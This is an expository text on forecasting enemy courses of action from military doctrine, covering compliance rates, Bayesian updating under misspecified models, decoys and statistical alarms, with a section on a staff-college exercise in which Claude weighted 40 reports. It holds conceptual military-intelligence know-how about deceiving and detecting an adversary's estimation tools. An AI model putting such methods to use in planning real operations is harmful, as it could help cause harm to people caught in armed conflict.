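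Dougherty's defence gives little reassurance to a staff with a doctrine-based tool, because it means that people can read the doctrine correctly and still get the forecast wrong. The disagreement also affects predictions about the next war. If the plan was the main problem, the same army could do much better under another plan, but if Cohen and O'Brien are right about its logistics and tactics, a new plan would help only a limited amount. The evidence from Kyiv partly supports both views, because leaders chose the number of fronts but the fuel shortages in their columns were unplanned.

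Neither reading shows how Russia would fight NATO. McDermott and Bartles warn that little from the first days in Ukraine applies to such a war, in which Russia would expect a strong opponent and would probably use the opening methods it left out in Ukraine. It would also have reason to fight nearer its own borders, where its supply lines would be shorter. A low compliance score from Kyiv is therefore weak evidence that Russia would depart from its doctrine against NATO.

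### Other armies

In 1940, doctrine was a good guide to how both sides would fight, and both armies did roughly what they had planned. French doctrine prescribed a "methodical battle", a deliberate style suited to another war of attrition, while German commanders planned to break through with tanks and keep going. Dougherty, drawing on the historian Robert Doughty, says that analysts correctly identified the main question before the battle, which was whether the Germans could pierce the French line and sustain the breakthrough. They could not answer it from doctrine. France followed its doctrine closely and lost, so a high compliance rate is little help in predicting whether an army will win.

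Egypt took a different course in October 1973, when it crossed the Suez Canal with an army the Soviet Union had largely equipped and trained. An analyst working from Soviet doctrine would have expected tanks to drive deep into Sinai soon after the crossing. Instead, the Egyptians dug in a few kilometres east of the canal. Their infantry had antitank missiles there, and air-defence missiles on the west bank still covered them. When they attacked farther east on 14 October, they lost many tanks. Egypt's commanders had begun with a plan that suited their army's limits. According to Dougherty, Western analysts expected Russia to do the same in 2022.

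Western armies can also surprise a forecaster who relies on their doctrine. Geroux thinks most Western commanders would find the "from the march" method too risky, and their manuals favour isolating a city and clearing it methodically. Yet in 2003 American armoured columns made "thunder runs" into the centre of Baghdad, which he considers a similar manoeuvre.

### Turning the record into a rate

To measure compliance, analysts write down what the doctrine predicts, specifically enough for an observer to check. For example, "artillery will fire on the outskirts before infantry enter the city" can be scored, but "the enemy will use artillery" is too vague. They also note which edition of the doctrine each prediction comes from. Two people then separately read the accounts of the operation and code each prediction as followed, partly followed, not followed or unknown. If they disagree, the prediction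 may need rewording.

The table scores the Kyiv assault in this way, with some evidence from Kharkiv. It uses the newer sequence for attacking a city and leaves out the Western force ratios.

| Prediction from Russian doctrine | Code | Probable reason for departure |
|---|---|---|
| Staffs size the force by the correlation of forces | Not followed (inferred) | Leaders' choice, bad intelligence |
| Air and missile strikes suppress air defences first | Not followed | Leaders' choice, perhaps inability |
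| Massed fires prepare the ground attack | Partly followed | Mixed |
| Units advance in combined-arms groups | Not followed | Inability, poor planning |
| Russia mobilises reserves for a large war | Not followed | Leaders' choice |
| Columns enter the city from the march | Followed | None |
| If the columns fail, troops encircle the city | Partly followed | Too few troops |

Russia fully followed one of the seven predictions (14 per cent), or three (43 per cent) if partial compliance counts. Reporting both percentages is better than giving each "partly" half a point, which would hide how much the result depends on those two rows.

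Seven predictions are very few, so the rate needs a margin of error. A common choice for small samples is the Wilson interval. For *k* predictions followed out of *n*, its two ends are:

[*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] ÷ (*n* + *z*²)

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The strict count gives a range of 3 to 51 per cent, and the looser count gives 16 to 75 per cent. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the formula treats the seven predictions as independent. The decision to treat the invasion as less than a war may explain both the weak air campaign and the lack of mobilisation, so the table contains fewer than seven separate pieces of evidence.

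To solve this, the analysts need data from more operations rather than more rows about Kyiv, and they should keep a separate rate for each prediction the tool relies on. If they find ten earlier river crossings by the 4th Brigade and similar units, and the bridging trucks came up the night before in six of them, the rate is 60 per cent, with an interval from 31 to 83 per cent.

They can put this compliance rate into the earlier Bayes calculation. Suppose the chance of seeing trucks before an attack is 80 per cent when the brigade follows its doctrine and 10 per cent when it doesn't, the same as for a defence or a withdrawal. The overall chance of seeing trucks before an attack is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 52 per cent. A sighting now raises the probability of an attack from 30 to 69 per cent, compared with 77 per cent using the doctrinal figure. If the drone finds an empty quarry, the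 probability falls to 19 per cent instead of 9. Across the interval for the compliance rate, the probability of an attack after a sighting runs from about 58 to 75 per cent.

How well the rate applies to the next operation depends on the reason for each departure. If all four exceptions happened in a year when the brigade had no trucks, and it has since received some, the analysts should probably leave those exceptions out. If one commander ordered all four and is still in charge, the analysts should give them more weight. The rate is only a starting figure, which analysts can revise using live reports once an operation begins.

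### Hindsight and famous failures

People who know how a battle ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and this hindsight bias affects both the choice of predictions and the coding. Geroux acknowledges that he is judging the Russians "after the fact", but considers this fair because their own history contained the warnings. In Berlin in 1945 and Grozny in 1994–1995, defenders ambushed and destroyed Russian columns that had driven into the city.

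In early 2022, a forecaster could reasonably have expected Kyiv to fall based on the same history. Geroux cites American specialist Lester Grau's list of 19 Soviet and Russian urban operations, of which 17 were victories, including Berlin. Some of those victories involved very heavy losses, and several came against weak or unprepared opponents. Berlin and Grozny became the obvious precedents after the Russian columns were destroyed in Bucha.

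The best protection against hindsight is to write the predictions before the operation, from a dated copy of the doctrine, and not change them afterward. For past wars, someone who does not know the battle can draw up the list from the manual, though few military analysts are unfamiliar enough with Kyiv to do this. The seven predictions in the table are open to hindsight because they come from accounts written after the assault. Forecasts published beforehand are also useful. Cohen and O'Brien want outsiders to record experts' predictions and confront the experts with their errors, which would also settle part of the argument with Renz.

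The choice of cases can distort the rate even if the coding is perfect. Historians and journals write far more about a disaster than about a brigade that crossed a river according to doctrine. Suppose an army makes 40 crossings and follows its doctrine in 30 of them. Writers describe eight of the ten departures but only four of the 30 crossings that followed doctrine. An analyst relying on these accounts will calculate that the army followed its doctrine in four of 12 cases, or 33 per cent, when the true figure is 75 per cent.

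Kyiv is an extreme example of this, because so many people studied it to explain a failure. To estimate how often an army follows its doctrine, analysts should first choose a period and a type of operation, then include every case they can find, however routine. If there are too many to code, they can code a random sample. Exercises can fill some of the gaps, but analysts should record them in a separate column, because troops in an exercise have usually rehearsed the doctrinal method and are not under fire.

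## How a doctrine mismatch produces a confident wrong estimate

The compliance rate for the 4th Brigade's river crossings corrected one number in the Bayes calculation, the chance of seeing bridging trucks before an attack. A doctrine mismatch can also distort the probabilities the staff start with, or leave the enemy's real plan off the list of courses of action. More reports usually correct a bad starting probability but not a misread indicator or a missing course of action, so a tool that keeps updating can assign near-certainty to a plan the enemy never had.

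### What more reports can repair

Suppose the enemy's manual stresses defence so heavily that the staff initially put the probability of an attack at 3 per cent, when 30 would have been reasonable. They correctly estimate how often drones would see bridging trucks in the quarry under each enemy course of action. A first sighting raises the probability of an attack to 20 per cent, a second on another night to 66 and a third to 94. The staff correct their poor initial estimate within days, provided it wasn't zero.

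Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, prove a general version of this. They study a program that plays against an opponent whose behaviour it doesn't know. The program has a list of "types", each a complete rule for how an opponent acts, and it updates the probability of each type after every move. If the opponent keeps to one type, that type is on the list, and every type starts with a probability above zero, the program's predictions eventually become accurate.

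In experiments with 78 simple two-player games, the program often identified the opponent's type after three to five rounds. The starting probabilities still affected its long-run payoffs because they changed its first moves, and the opponent adapted to those moves. Similarly, a division that corrects its estimate on the third night has already spent two nights preparing for the wrong battle.

An indicator that no longer has its doctrinal meaning is harder to deal with. Suppose the brigade now keeps its bridging trucks well back, so drones are no more likely to find them in the quarry before an attack than before a defence. The tool still uses the old figure of 80 per cent. Each time a drone finds the quarry empty, the tool cuts the odds of an attack relative to a defence by more than three-quarters. After three empty nights it has lowered the probability of an attack from 30 per cent to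 about half of one per cent, even though the brigade may be loading its boats. More reports of an empty quarry would lower the probability further.

To fix this, the staff need data from operations whose outcome they know, such as the ten earlier crossings behind the compliance rate. Reports from the current operation are not enough, because an empty quarry looks the same whether the brigade has changed its methods or has no plan to attack. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of programs that model opponents, points out that early methods assumed fixed behaviour. Many methods also assume that the modeller knows which factors affect the opponent's decisions. If a model lacks one of these factors and can't reconstruct it from past observations, its predictions can be very unreliable. For the brigade, the missing factor might be a fuel shortage or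 a new commander's dislike of pontoon bridges.

An enemy course of action missing from the hypothesis set keeps a probability of zero however many reports arrive, because Bayes' rule can only multiply that zero. Someone has to add the course and then score the earlier reports against it. Whether the boat crossing in the marsh was a missing course or a misread indicator depends on how the staff worded their list. If "attack" meant any attack across the river, the list covered the crossing and the tool had the wrong indicators for it. If "attack" meant only an attack by pontoon bridge, the crossing was missing from the list.

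Even a complete list of types can fail if the enemy changes its behavior partway through. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of an opponent who switches between a type that always plays A and a type that always plays B. The usual formula multiplies probabilities over the whole history, so once both moves have appeared, both types have zero probability and the program can no longer predict anything. A formula that adds the probabilities can handle this opponent, but it can remain unsure about one who never switches. If the opponent always plays A and the only alternative type plays A and B at random, the formula never gives the correct type a probability above two-thirds.

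### Twenty reports on an enemy that follows neither option

Suppose a tool gives two options for the brigade a starting probability of 50 per cent each. Option A is an attack across the river, and option B is a defence of the bank. The indicator is heavy night traffic on the river road, which the tool assumes will appear in 30 per cent of reports under A and 10 per cent under B. In fact, the brigade is driving north along the road to join a battle 60 kilometres away, and half of all reports show heavy traffic.

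Each report of heavy traffic triples the odds of A against B, because 30 is three times 10. Each report without it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. After 20 independent reports, ten with heavy traffic and ten without, the odds in favour of A are:

(0.30/0.10)¹⁰ × (0.70/0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 4,784 to one

| Reports | With heavy traffic | Odds of A against B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
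| 2 | 1 | 2.3 to one | 70 per cent |
| 10 | 5 | 69 to one | 98.6 per cent |
| 20 | 10 | 4,784 to one | 99.98 per cent |
| 40 | 20 | About 23 million to one | Over 99.9999 per cent |

The tool now gives a probability of almost 1 to an attack that nobody is planning. Option A fits the reports poorly, because if it were true, exactly ten of the 20 reports would show heavy traffic only about 3 per cent of the time. But under B the chance is about six in a million, and the tool can only divide its probability between these two options. Albrecht and colleagues likewise note that the probabilities of their types rank the types against one another but are "no measure of truth", so a separate test of fit is needed to check whether the leading type is right.

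The calculation also depends on the reports being independent. If all 20 came from four drone flights, and two of those flights saw heavy traffic, the evidence would justify only an 84 per cent probability for A. A tool that counts all 20 as independent would be overconfident even with a complete list.

### Why probability gathers on the nearest option

Longer lists and other kinds of report give the same result. As independent reports accumulate, probability gathers on the option whose predictions are closest to what the enemy actually does. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If each possible report *x* really occurs with probability *p*(*x*), and an option predicts it with probability *q*(*x*), the divergence is:

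D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln[*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)]

The sum runs over all possible reports. The divergence is zero when the option's predictions are exactly right and positive otherwise. For option A it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7), or 0.087, and for option B it is 0.511. On average, each report adds the difference, 0.424, to the natural logarithm of the odds for A. Twenty reports add about 8.47, which is the logarithm of the 4,784 in the table.

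The divergence compares only the reports that each option predicts. Two plans can produce similar reports but have very different consequences for the division, as the march north and the attack do here. If an option assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, its divergence is infinite, so a single report can eliminate an option that is right about almost everything else.

An early proof, *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966), showed that probability ends up on a set of one or more options, though it need not settle within that set. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that probability gathers near the closest option in much richer models. The 2006 proof requires independent observations from a source that doesn't change, and enough starting probability near the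 closest option. An enemy who adapts from week to week breaks the first requirement, so a real estimate may keep shifting.

Statistics also has exceptions. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) used models that assumed constant noise in data where the noise varied. As the data grew, the probability shifted to worse and more complex models.

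When two options are about equally wrong, the tool can still strongly favour one instead of keeping both near 50 per cent, because samples vary by chance and small differences have large effects. In the traffic example, the two options balance when about 18.6 per cent of reports show heavy traffic. If 21 reports in 100 show heavy traffic, the tool gives A 96 per cent, and if 16 do, it gives B 97 per cent. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, found this behaviour in biology, where it can produce false confidence in one evolutionary tree over another.

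Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found this overconfidence in economics. They re-examined a well-known comparison of nine economic models in which one model had 99 per cent of the probability. When they resampled the data 1,000 times, one model passed 99 per cent in 35 per cent of the samples, but which model did so varied among five. Using regression models, they showed that the risk of overconfidence is high when a small set of options makes very different predictions. "Defend, attack or withdraw" is such a set. The risk also rises when the options underestimate how much the data vary, as a template with fixed distances and march rates probably would.

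### When a wrong model does no harm

A program can have the wrong opponent types and still choose the right actions. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, an opponent alternates between left and right, starting with left. The program's list contains two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type matches the opponent's moves only about half the time. If the program only has to match the opponent's move once, it succeeds by the second move, because both types correctly predict right for that move.

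Now suppose the program's only rule is right, left, right, left. It chooses the wrong side every time, and each time it calculates that the next move will succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list "critical" because it can trap the program in a loop of actions that never finish the task, even though a different action would.

For lists that are not critical, they compare the program with an ideal version that always knows the opponent's type. If the program only takes actions that the ideal version might also have taken, it has the same chance as the ideal version of eventually finishing the task. A stricter condition, called probabilistic bisimulation, requires both versions to move between equivalent situations with the same probabilities, which also gives them the same chance of finishing by any given deadline.

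For the division, a wrong template is therefore harmless if the right one would have led to the same orders. A reserve at a crossroads close to both the marsh and the southern crossing could meet the brigade at either. But the staff can't check Albrecht and colleagues' conditions beforehand without knowing how the enemy really behaves. The proofs also assume that the program sees every move, which a staff never does, and Albrecht and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to models with partial observation.

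### Forty reports at the staff college

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes an exercise at the U.S. Army's Command and General Staff College in which a student group with no intelligence officer had to choose the most likely enemy course of action from a fixed list of five. The students gave Claude, an LLM from Anthropic, the scenario documents, templates for staff products, and instructions to cite its sources and use doctrinal terms.

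The exercise supplied 40 scripted reports. The students entered each one word for word, and Claude assessed how it affected the weight of evidence for each course. After the last report, Claude's assessment was:

| Enemy course | Probability | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopment at Lop Buri | 60–65 per cent | A brigade's main body moving towards the eastern route, with air defence, aviation and special forces |
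| Attack at Tak Fa | 30–35 per cent | Heavy bridging and electronic surveillance equipment on another route |
| Two courses in the western sector | Under 5 per cent | No sign of a main effort there |
| Positional defence | Under 5 per cent | Enemy advancing aggressively |

Much of the case for Tak Fa came from the bridging units. Claude inferred that the enemy would not commit a bridging battalion to a fixing attack, which is meant only to hold defenders in place while the main attack goes elsewhere. This inference resembles the one about the 4th Brigade's trucks. It holds only if the enemy allots bridges as its doctrine suggests and the bridges are not a decoy. The students thought Claude had given the bridges too little weight. They kept its assessment as a contrary view to see whether later reports would support it.

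The report also noted that the evidence pointed in two directions, which might be explained by a dual-axis attack, with the enemy ready to push through on either route and one brigade following whichever attack succeeded first. The report did not assign this possibility its own probability. The written advice partly accounted for it by telling both friendly divisions to prepare for a main attack, but anyone who read only the percentages would have missed it.

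An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the dual-axis attack starts at 10 per cent and the other two courses at 45 per cent each. The probability of seeing the eastward troop movements is 0.8 under Lop Buri, 0.2 under Tak Fa and 0.7 under the dual-axis attack. For the bridging, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7. Together, the two pieces of evidence raise the dual-axis attack from 10 to 25 per cent, because it is the only course under which both are likely. If it is not on the list, that 25 per cent goes to the other two courses.

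Noll and McConnell do not say which course was true, so the exercise provides no evidence about Claude's accuracy. It was also a weak test of whether the list was missing a course, because the students had to choose from the five they were given, and the script's author probably had one of those in mind.

### How far the arithmetic applies to a language model

Claude's final odds were about two to one between the two leading courses. If the two courses started out equally likely, 40 reports moved the odds far less than 20 reports did in the traffic example. The evidence may have been evenly balanced, or Claude may not have been multiplying probabilities. Noll and McConnell do not give the probability that Claude assigned to each report under each course, so nobody can check its percentages against Bayes' rule.

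Research on whether LLMs follow Bayes' rule has produced mixed results. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) replicated studies first run on people and found that the final probabilities from GPT-4o and a Claude model roughly matched those implied by their own earlier answers. But the models often gave extreme answers. In one of the replicated studies, 75 per cent of GPT-4o's final probabilities and 89 per cent of the Claude model's were 0.95 or higher. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models' probabilities correlated only moderately with the Bayesian ones. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the differences.

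More capable models seem to update their beliefs better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested models on the game Twenty Questions and on classifying invented proteins, where the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. LLMs generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered directly. Models that reasoned step by step calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler protein problems and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also closely approximated the correct probabilities in problems that have no exact solution.

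The 99.98 per cent in the traffic example is therefore a good prediction of what an LLM will report if it writes down the chances and runs the calculation in code. If the LLM instead states a percentage after reading the reports, the example shows which option is likely to gain, but the figure could be very different. Better arithmetic would make the tool reach 99.98 per cent more reliably, but would not add the missing course of action.

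An LLM has an advantage over a tool with a fixed list because it can suggest a new course partway through. In Filbry and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions, the model removed and added possible animals after each answer. Claude mentioned a dual-axis attack, but its probabilities still covered only the original five courses.

### The collection loop

In the discussion so far, reports arrived regardless of what the tool predicted. In an operation, the estimate helps decide where drones and patrols go, and their reports then update the estimate. This loop can keep a wrong estimate in place, because the drones and patrols spend most of their time where the template predicts activity.

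Suppose one enemy convoy an hour passes the quarry and one an hour uses the eastern road. The tool predicts an attack, so drones spend eight hours a day over the quarry and two over the road. They report eight convoys that suggest an attack and two that suggest a withdrawal. If it counts reports, the tool now favours an attack by four to one, and the staff may move another hour of flying to the quarry. Dividing the sightings by the hours flown would show equal traffic in both places, but the tool can do this only if it has the flight records as well as the sightings.

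A tool that handles flying hours correctly can still leave the marsh unobserved. Filbry and colleagues describe a standard way to choose the next observation, expected information gain, which measures how much an observation should reduce uncertainty about the options, on average, given their current probabilities. With the original river estimate, a flight over the quarry has an expected gain of 0.35 bits. A flight over the marsh has an expected gain of zero because all three courses give the same chance of seeing anything there, so a perfectly logical planner would never send a drone there to tell them apart.

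If the staff added a boat crossing to the list at 5 per cent, a flight over the marsh would become useful. Suppose a drone would see activity there eight times in ten before a boat crossing and one time in fifty otherwise. The flight's expected information gain would be about 0.15 bits, nearly half that of the quarry in the original estimate. Leaving a course of action off the list therefore also keeps the staff from collecting the evidence that would have led them to add it.

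Economic theory on learning from a wrong model supports this. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that the closest wrong model depends on how often the learner takes each action. Two divisions facing the same enemy could therefore become confident in different wrong options if one mostly watches the quarry and the other mostly watches the marsh.

The staff-college exercise could not show this effect because its reports were scripted. But the students had also given Claude instructions for producing a collection plan, which would link indicators to named areas and assign sensors to them hour by hour. If a staff in a real operation used the same model for the estimate and the collection plan, an error in the template would affect both.

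### An enemy who knows the template

The 4th Brigade's commander knows his own doctrine and can guess that the division is relying on it. He can test that guess by moving a few bridging trucks and watching whether more drones appear over the quarry.

The brigade's most useful decoy takes little effort and changes the division's estimate a lot. A few trucks parked in the quarry for one night raise the tool's probability of an attack to 77 per cent, as a genuine sighting did. If the trucks stay a second night and the tool treats the new sighting as independent, the probability reaches 96 per cent. The brigade can then defend the river while the division waits for an attack, or cross the marsh in boats while the drones and the reserve are near the southern crossing.

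The adversary can also avoid producing the indicators by keeping the trucks under cover, which lowers the estimated probability of an attack each time a drone finds the quarry empty. To delay the division's decision, he can supply evidence for two courses of action at once.

The staff can allow for decoys by raising their estimate of how often a defending brigade would show trucks in the quarry. If they set it at six times in ten, a sighting raises the probability of an attack only from 30 to 39 per cent. The sighting is then weak evidence, and they have to rely on indicators that are harder to fake. The six-in-ten figure is also a guess about what the commander intends, and he may change his methods again once he sees that the decoy has stopped working. Comparing the reports with the template would not expose the decoy, because he placed the trucks to match the template.

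## Detecting the mismatch while operations are under way

To catch a doctrine mismatch during an operation, the staff have to check whether the reports are plausible under the leading course, which the tool's probabilities do not show. In the traffic example, ten of 20 reports showed heavy traffic on the river road, and the tool put the probability of an attack (option A) at 99.98 per cent, but the brigade was driving north. Under option A, each report has a 30 per cent chance of showing heavy traffic, so ten or more heavy reports in 20 would occur only 4.8 per cent of the time.

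This figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 4.8 per cent is reason for suspicion but little more. If the pattern continues to 20 heavy reports in 40, the p-value falls to about 0.6 per cent, even as the tool assigns A a higher probability. Option B, a defence of the bank, fits the reports far worse than A, so rejecting A would not support B. The staff should instead look for a course that is not on the list.

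Analysts also have to decide beforehand what counts as extreme. The 4.8 per cent covers only a surplus of heavy traffic. A test that also counted a shortage would give between 8 and 10 per cent, depending on the method, and some analysts would then see no problem.

### Testing predictions that change from report to report

Simple counting works if the template gives every report the same chance of heavy traffic. Often it doesn't, because doctrine may make heavy traffic unlikely on most nights and very likely on the night before an attack. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, designed a test for predictions that change like this. At each step, the hypothesis gives a probability for every action the opponent could take, and the test then proceeds as follows:

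1. Record the opponent's actual action and add it to the real history.
2. Draw an imaginary action from the predicted probabilities and add it to a comparison history. Do the same for another 50 or so imaginary histories.
3. Score how well each history fits the predictions, subtract the comparison history's score, and average the differences over all the steps so far.
4. Fit a curve to the differences for the imaginary histories, which show how much the result varies by chance when the hypothesis is right. Divide the curve's height at the real difference by its height at the peak. Reject the hypothesis if this approximate p-value is below 0.01.

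The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the differences are often lopsided early on.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores. The first divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the most likely action. Under option A, a report of light traffic scores 1 and one of heavy traffic scores 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. The 20 real reports average 0.71, below the 0.83 expected under A. The second score compares the probability of the action taken with the probabilities of actions drawn from the hypothesis. The third compares how often each action occurred with how often the hypothesis predicted it overall.

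In the first experiments, opponents chose actions according to random probabilities that changed at every step. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps, giving the test the right hypothesis in half and a wrong one in the rest. With most combinations of scores, the test made the correct decision at nearly 100 per cent of steps, whether the opponent had two, ten or 20 possible actions. Even with ten imaginary histories, accuracy averaged 90 per cent. The third score failed when used alone, because over a long interaction all the random opponents used each action about equally often. A tool that checks only whether the enemy attacks as often as its doctrine suggests could fail in the same way.

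The second set of experiments used opponents that adapted to the other player in 78 simple games. The test usually accepted correct hypotheses but often failed to reject wrong ones. It never probes the opponent, so it can't detect errors in parts of the hypothesis that the game never reaches. When Albrecht and Ramamoorthy made the player running the test act at random, so that the games reached more situations, detection improved greatly for opponents built from decision trees but stayed relatively low for those built from neural networks, some of which behaved almost identically.

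These accuracies are averages over 10,000 steps, so they give little indication of how accurate the method would be for a staff with 20 or 40 reports. The method also assumes that the tester sees every action and knows all the possible ones, but a division watching the 4th Brigade does neither.

The staff can test each course separately or the whole estimate at once. Albrecht and colleagues show that a list of behaviours and their probabilities can be combined into a single predicted behaviour. Early on, when no course is much more probable than the others, testing the combination shows whether the list as a whole is failing to predict what the enemy does. Once course A has a probability of 99.98 per cent, testing the combination is practically the same as testing A.

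### The cost of looking repeatedly

The 4.8 per cent is valid only if the staff planned to run the test once, after the 20th report. In practice they would probably run it after every report and react to the first low value. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* describes the same problem in medical trials, where doctors also want to stop as soon as a result looks clear. If two treatments are equally good and the doctors test at the 5 per cent level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14 per cent after five tests, 19 per cent after ten, 25 per cent after 20 and 53 per cent after 1,000. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, the p-value will inevitably fall below 0.05 if testing continues long enough, even when the true effect is zero.

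*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the predicted behaviour. If the prediction is right, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. A large gain is therefore evidence that the prediction is wrong.

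For the brigade, suppose the gambler bets that heavy traffic appears in half of the reports. Each heavy report multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each light one by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. After ten heavy and ten light reports, the stake is 5.7, well short of 20. If the mix stays the same, the stake passes 20 after about 35 reports. A test that the staff can check at any time therefore needs about 15 more reports than a single planned test.

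A smaller departure takes much longer to detect. In a simulated soccer game on a small grid, Gauthier and colleagues made an attacker slightly more timid than its stated policy. Detection time grew with the inverse square of the change, as their theory predicted, so a departure half as large took about four times as long to detect. If the brigade's true rate of heavy traffic were 40 per cent instead of 50, the staff would need nearly four times as many reports. The gambler does not need to know the size of the departure. In a second simulation, which used a mixture of bets on several possible sizes, detection time followed the same inverse-square rule.

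A staff that monitors several indicators is more likely to raise a false alarm. With four indicators and a 5 per cent limit on the chance of any false alarm, the stake on one of them must reach 80 before the staff raises an alarm. Gauthier and colleagues also tested a looser rule, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Under that rule, two indicators at 40 each would be enough. In 300 simulated runs, the looser rule never raised the alarm later than the strict one.

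### Log scores and a running alarm

A simpler monitor uses the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability the tool gave to what then happened. Under option A, a light report scores −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a heavy one scores −ln 0.3, or 1.20. If A is right, the average should be about 0.61 nats a report. The brigade driving north produces an average of 0.78. A single report gives almost no evidence of this 0.17 gap, but the excess adds up over many reports.

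A cumulative-sum alarm adds up the excess. After each report, the staff add the log score to a running total and subtract a reference value halfway between 0.61 and 0.78. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + log score − 0.696)

A heavy report then adds 0.51 and a light one subtracts 0.34. These amounts are in the ratio three to two, so the staff can add three points for each heavy report and subtract two for each light one. They raise the alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold. The table gives the exact averages for independent reports, starting from a total of zero.

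| Threshold | Reports needed to detect the drive north | Reports before a false alarm if A is right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points (1.5 nats) | 11 | 38 |
| 12 points (2.0 nats) | 16 | 83 |
| 15 points (2.5 nats) | 22 | 163 |
| 18 points (3.1 nats) | 28 | 301 |

At ten reports a day, the lowest threshold (nine points) detects the movement in about a day but gives a false alarm every four days. The highest (18 points) takes nearly three days and gives one false alarm a month. A staff could use both, sending an extra drone at nine points and reconsidering the estimate at 18.

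Resetting the total to zero matters when an enemy changes its behaviour late. Suppose 60 of the first 200 reports show heavy traffic, exactly as A predicts, and 10 of the next 20 do too. That makes 70 heavy reports in 220, and A would produce at least that many about 30 per cent of the time, so a test over the whole history would miss the change. The cumulative sum cannot fall below zero, so the early reports cannot offset the later ones.

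The alarm responds only to scores that are too high. If heavy traffic appeared in just 10 per cent of reports, A would be wrong, but the average score would fall to 0.44 and the alarm would not sound. The staff therefore need a second total for scores that are persistently too low. They also need a policy for events the tool gave zero probability, since a single report of one has an infinite log score. The alarm should sound at once if boats really have landed, but a misread image could produce the same score.

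The cumulative sum is a well-established method for detecting a change in behaviour. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) explains that, when the behaviour before and after the change is known, the standard version has the shortest worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. For this enemy, it would add 0.511 for a heavy report and subtract 0.336 for a light one, almost the same as the log-score rule. A real staff would not know the new behaviour. For such cases, Shin and colleagues developed alarms that need neither a full model of the data nor independent observations.

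They tested one on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the points difference in each game from 2010 to 2018. They defined poor form as an average of −1 or worse and set the threshold to allow at most one false alarm per 1,000 games on average, or more than ten seasons. The alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. A basketball season has 82 games with undisputed scores, which is much better data than an intelligence section gets.

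Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) show in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how much smoothing the data can affect detection. They trained two cooperating programs, one that described a target and one that moved to it, and changed the reward after 20,000 rounds. A detector working on smoothed results detected the change after 104 rounds on average, but it had already raised about 298 false alarms. The same detector on raw results raised none but missed the change in two of three runs. Their own method, which also measured how abruptly the smoothed results changed, took 251 rounds and raised about 11 false alarms. Each method had only three runs and the delays varied widely, so these figures illustrate the trade-off between detecting a change and avoiding false alarms better than they rank the methods.

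### Unfamiliar inputs and opponents who change strategy

Open-set recognition allows a classifier to reject an input instead of assigning it to a known category. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) applies it to drones' radio signals. The classifier has to name the drone types in its training data and label every other type "unknown". By contrast, *A GRU-Based Method for Predicting Intention of Aerial Targets* uses a closed list of seven intentions, including attack, retreat and feint, so an aircraft doing something else still gets one of those labels.

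An "unknown" label helps most when the enemy brings new equipment. It would help little with the boats in the marsh if the classifier recognised every boat, because the surprise would be how the brigade used them. A tool needs to check for unfamiliar combinations and sequences as well as unfamiliar objects.

Research on opponents who change strategy has mostly assumed long series of games. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a player who can't see the opponent's actions. The method restarts its learning when the opponent seems to have changed policy. One proven limit on the player's total loss grows with the square root of the product of the number of games and the number of changes, so four times as many changes would at most double the limit. This guarantee is useful over thousands of games, but it doesn't rule out a serious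 loss in the first one, when a division could lose its reserve.

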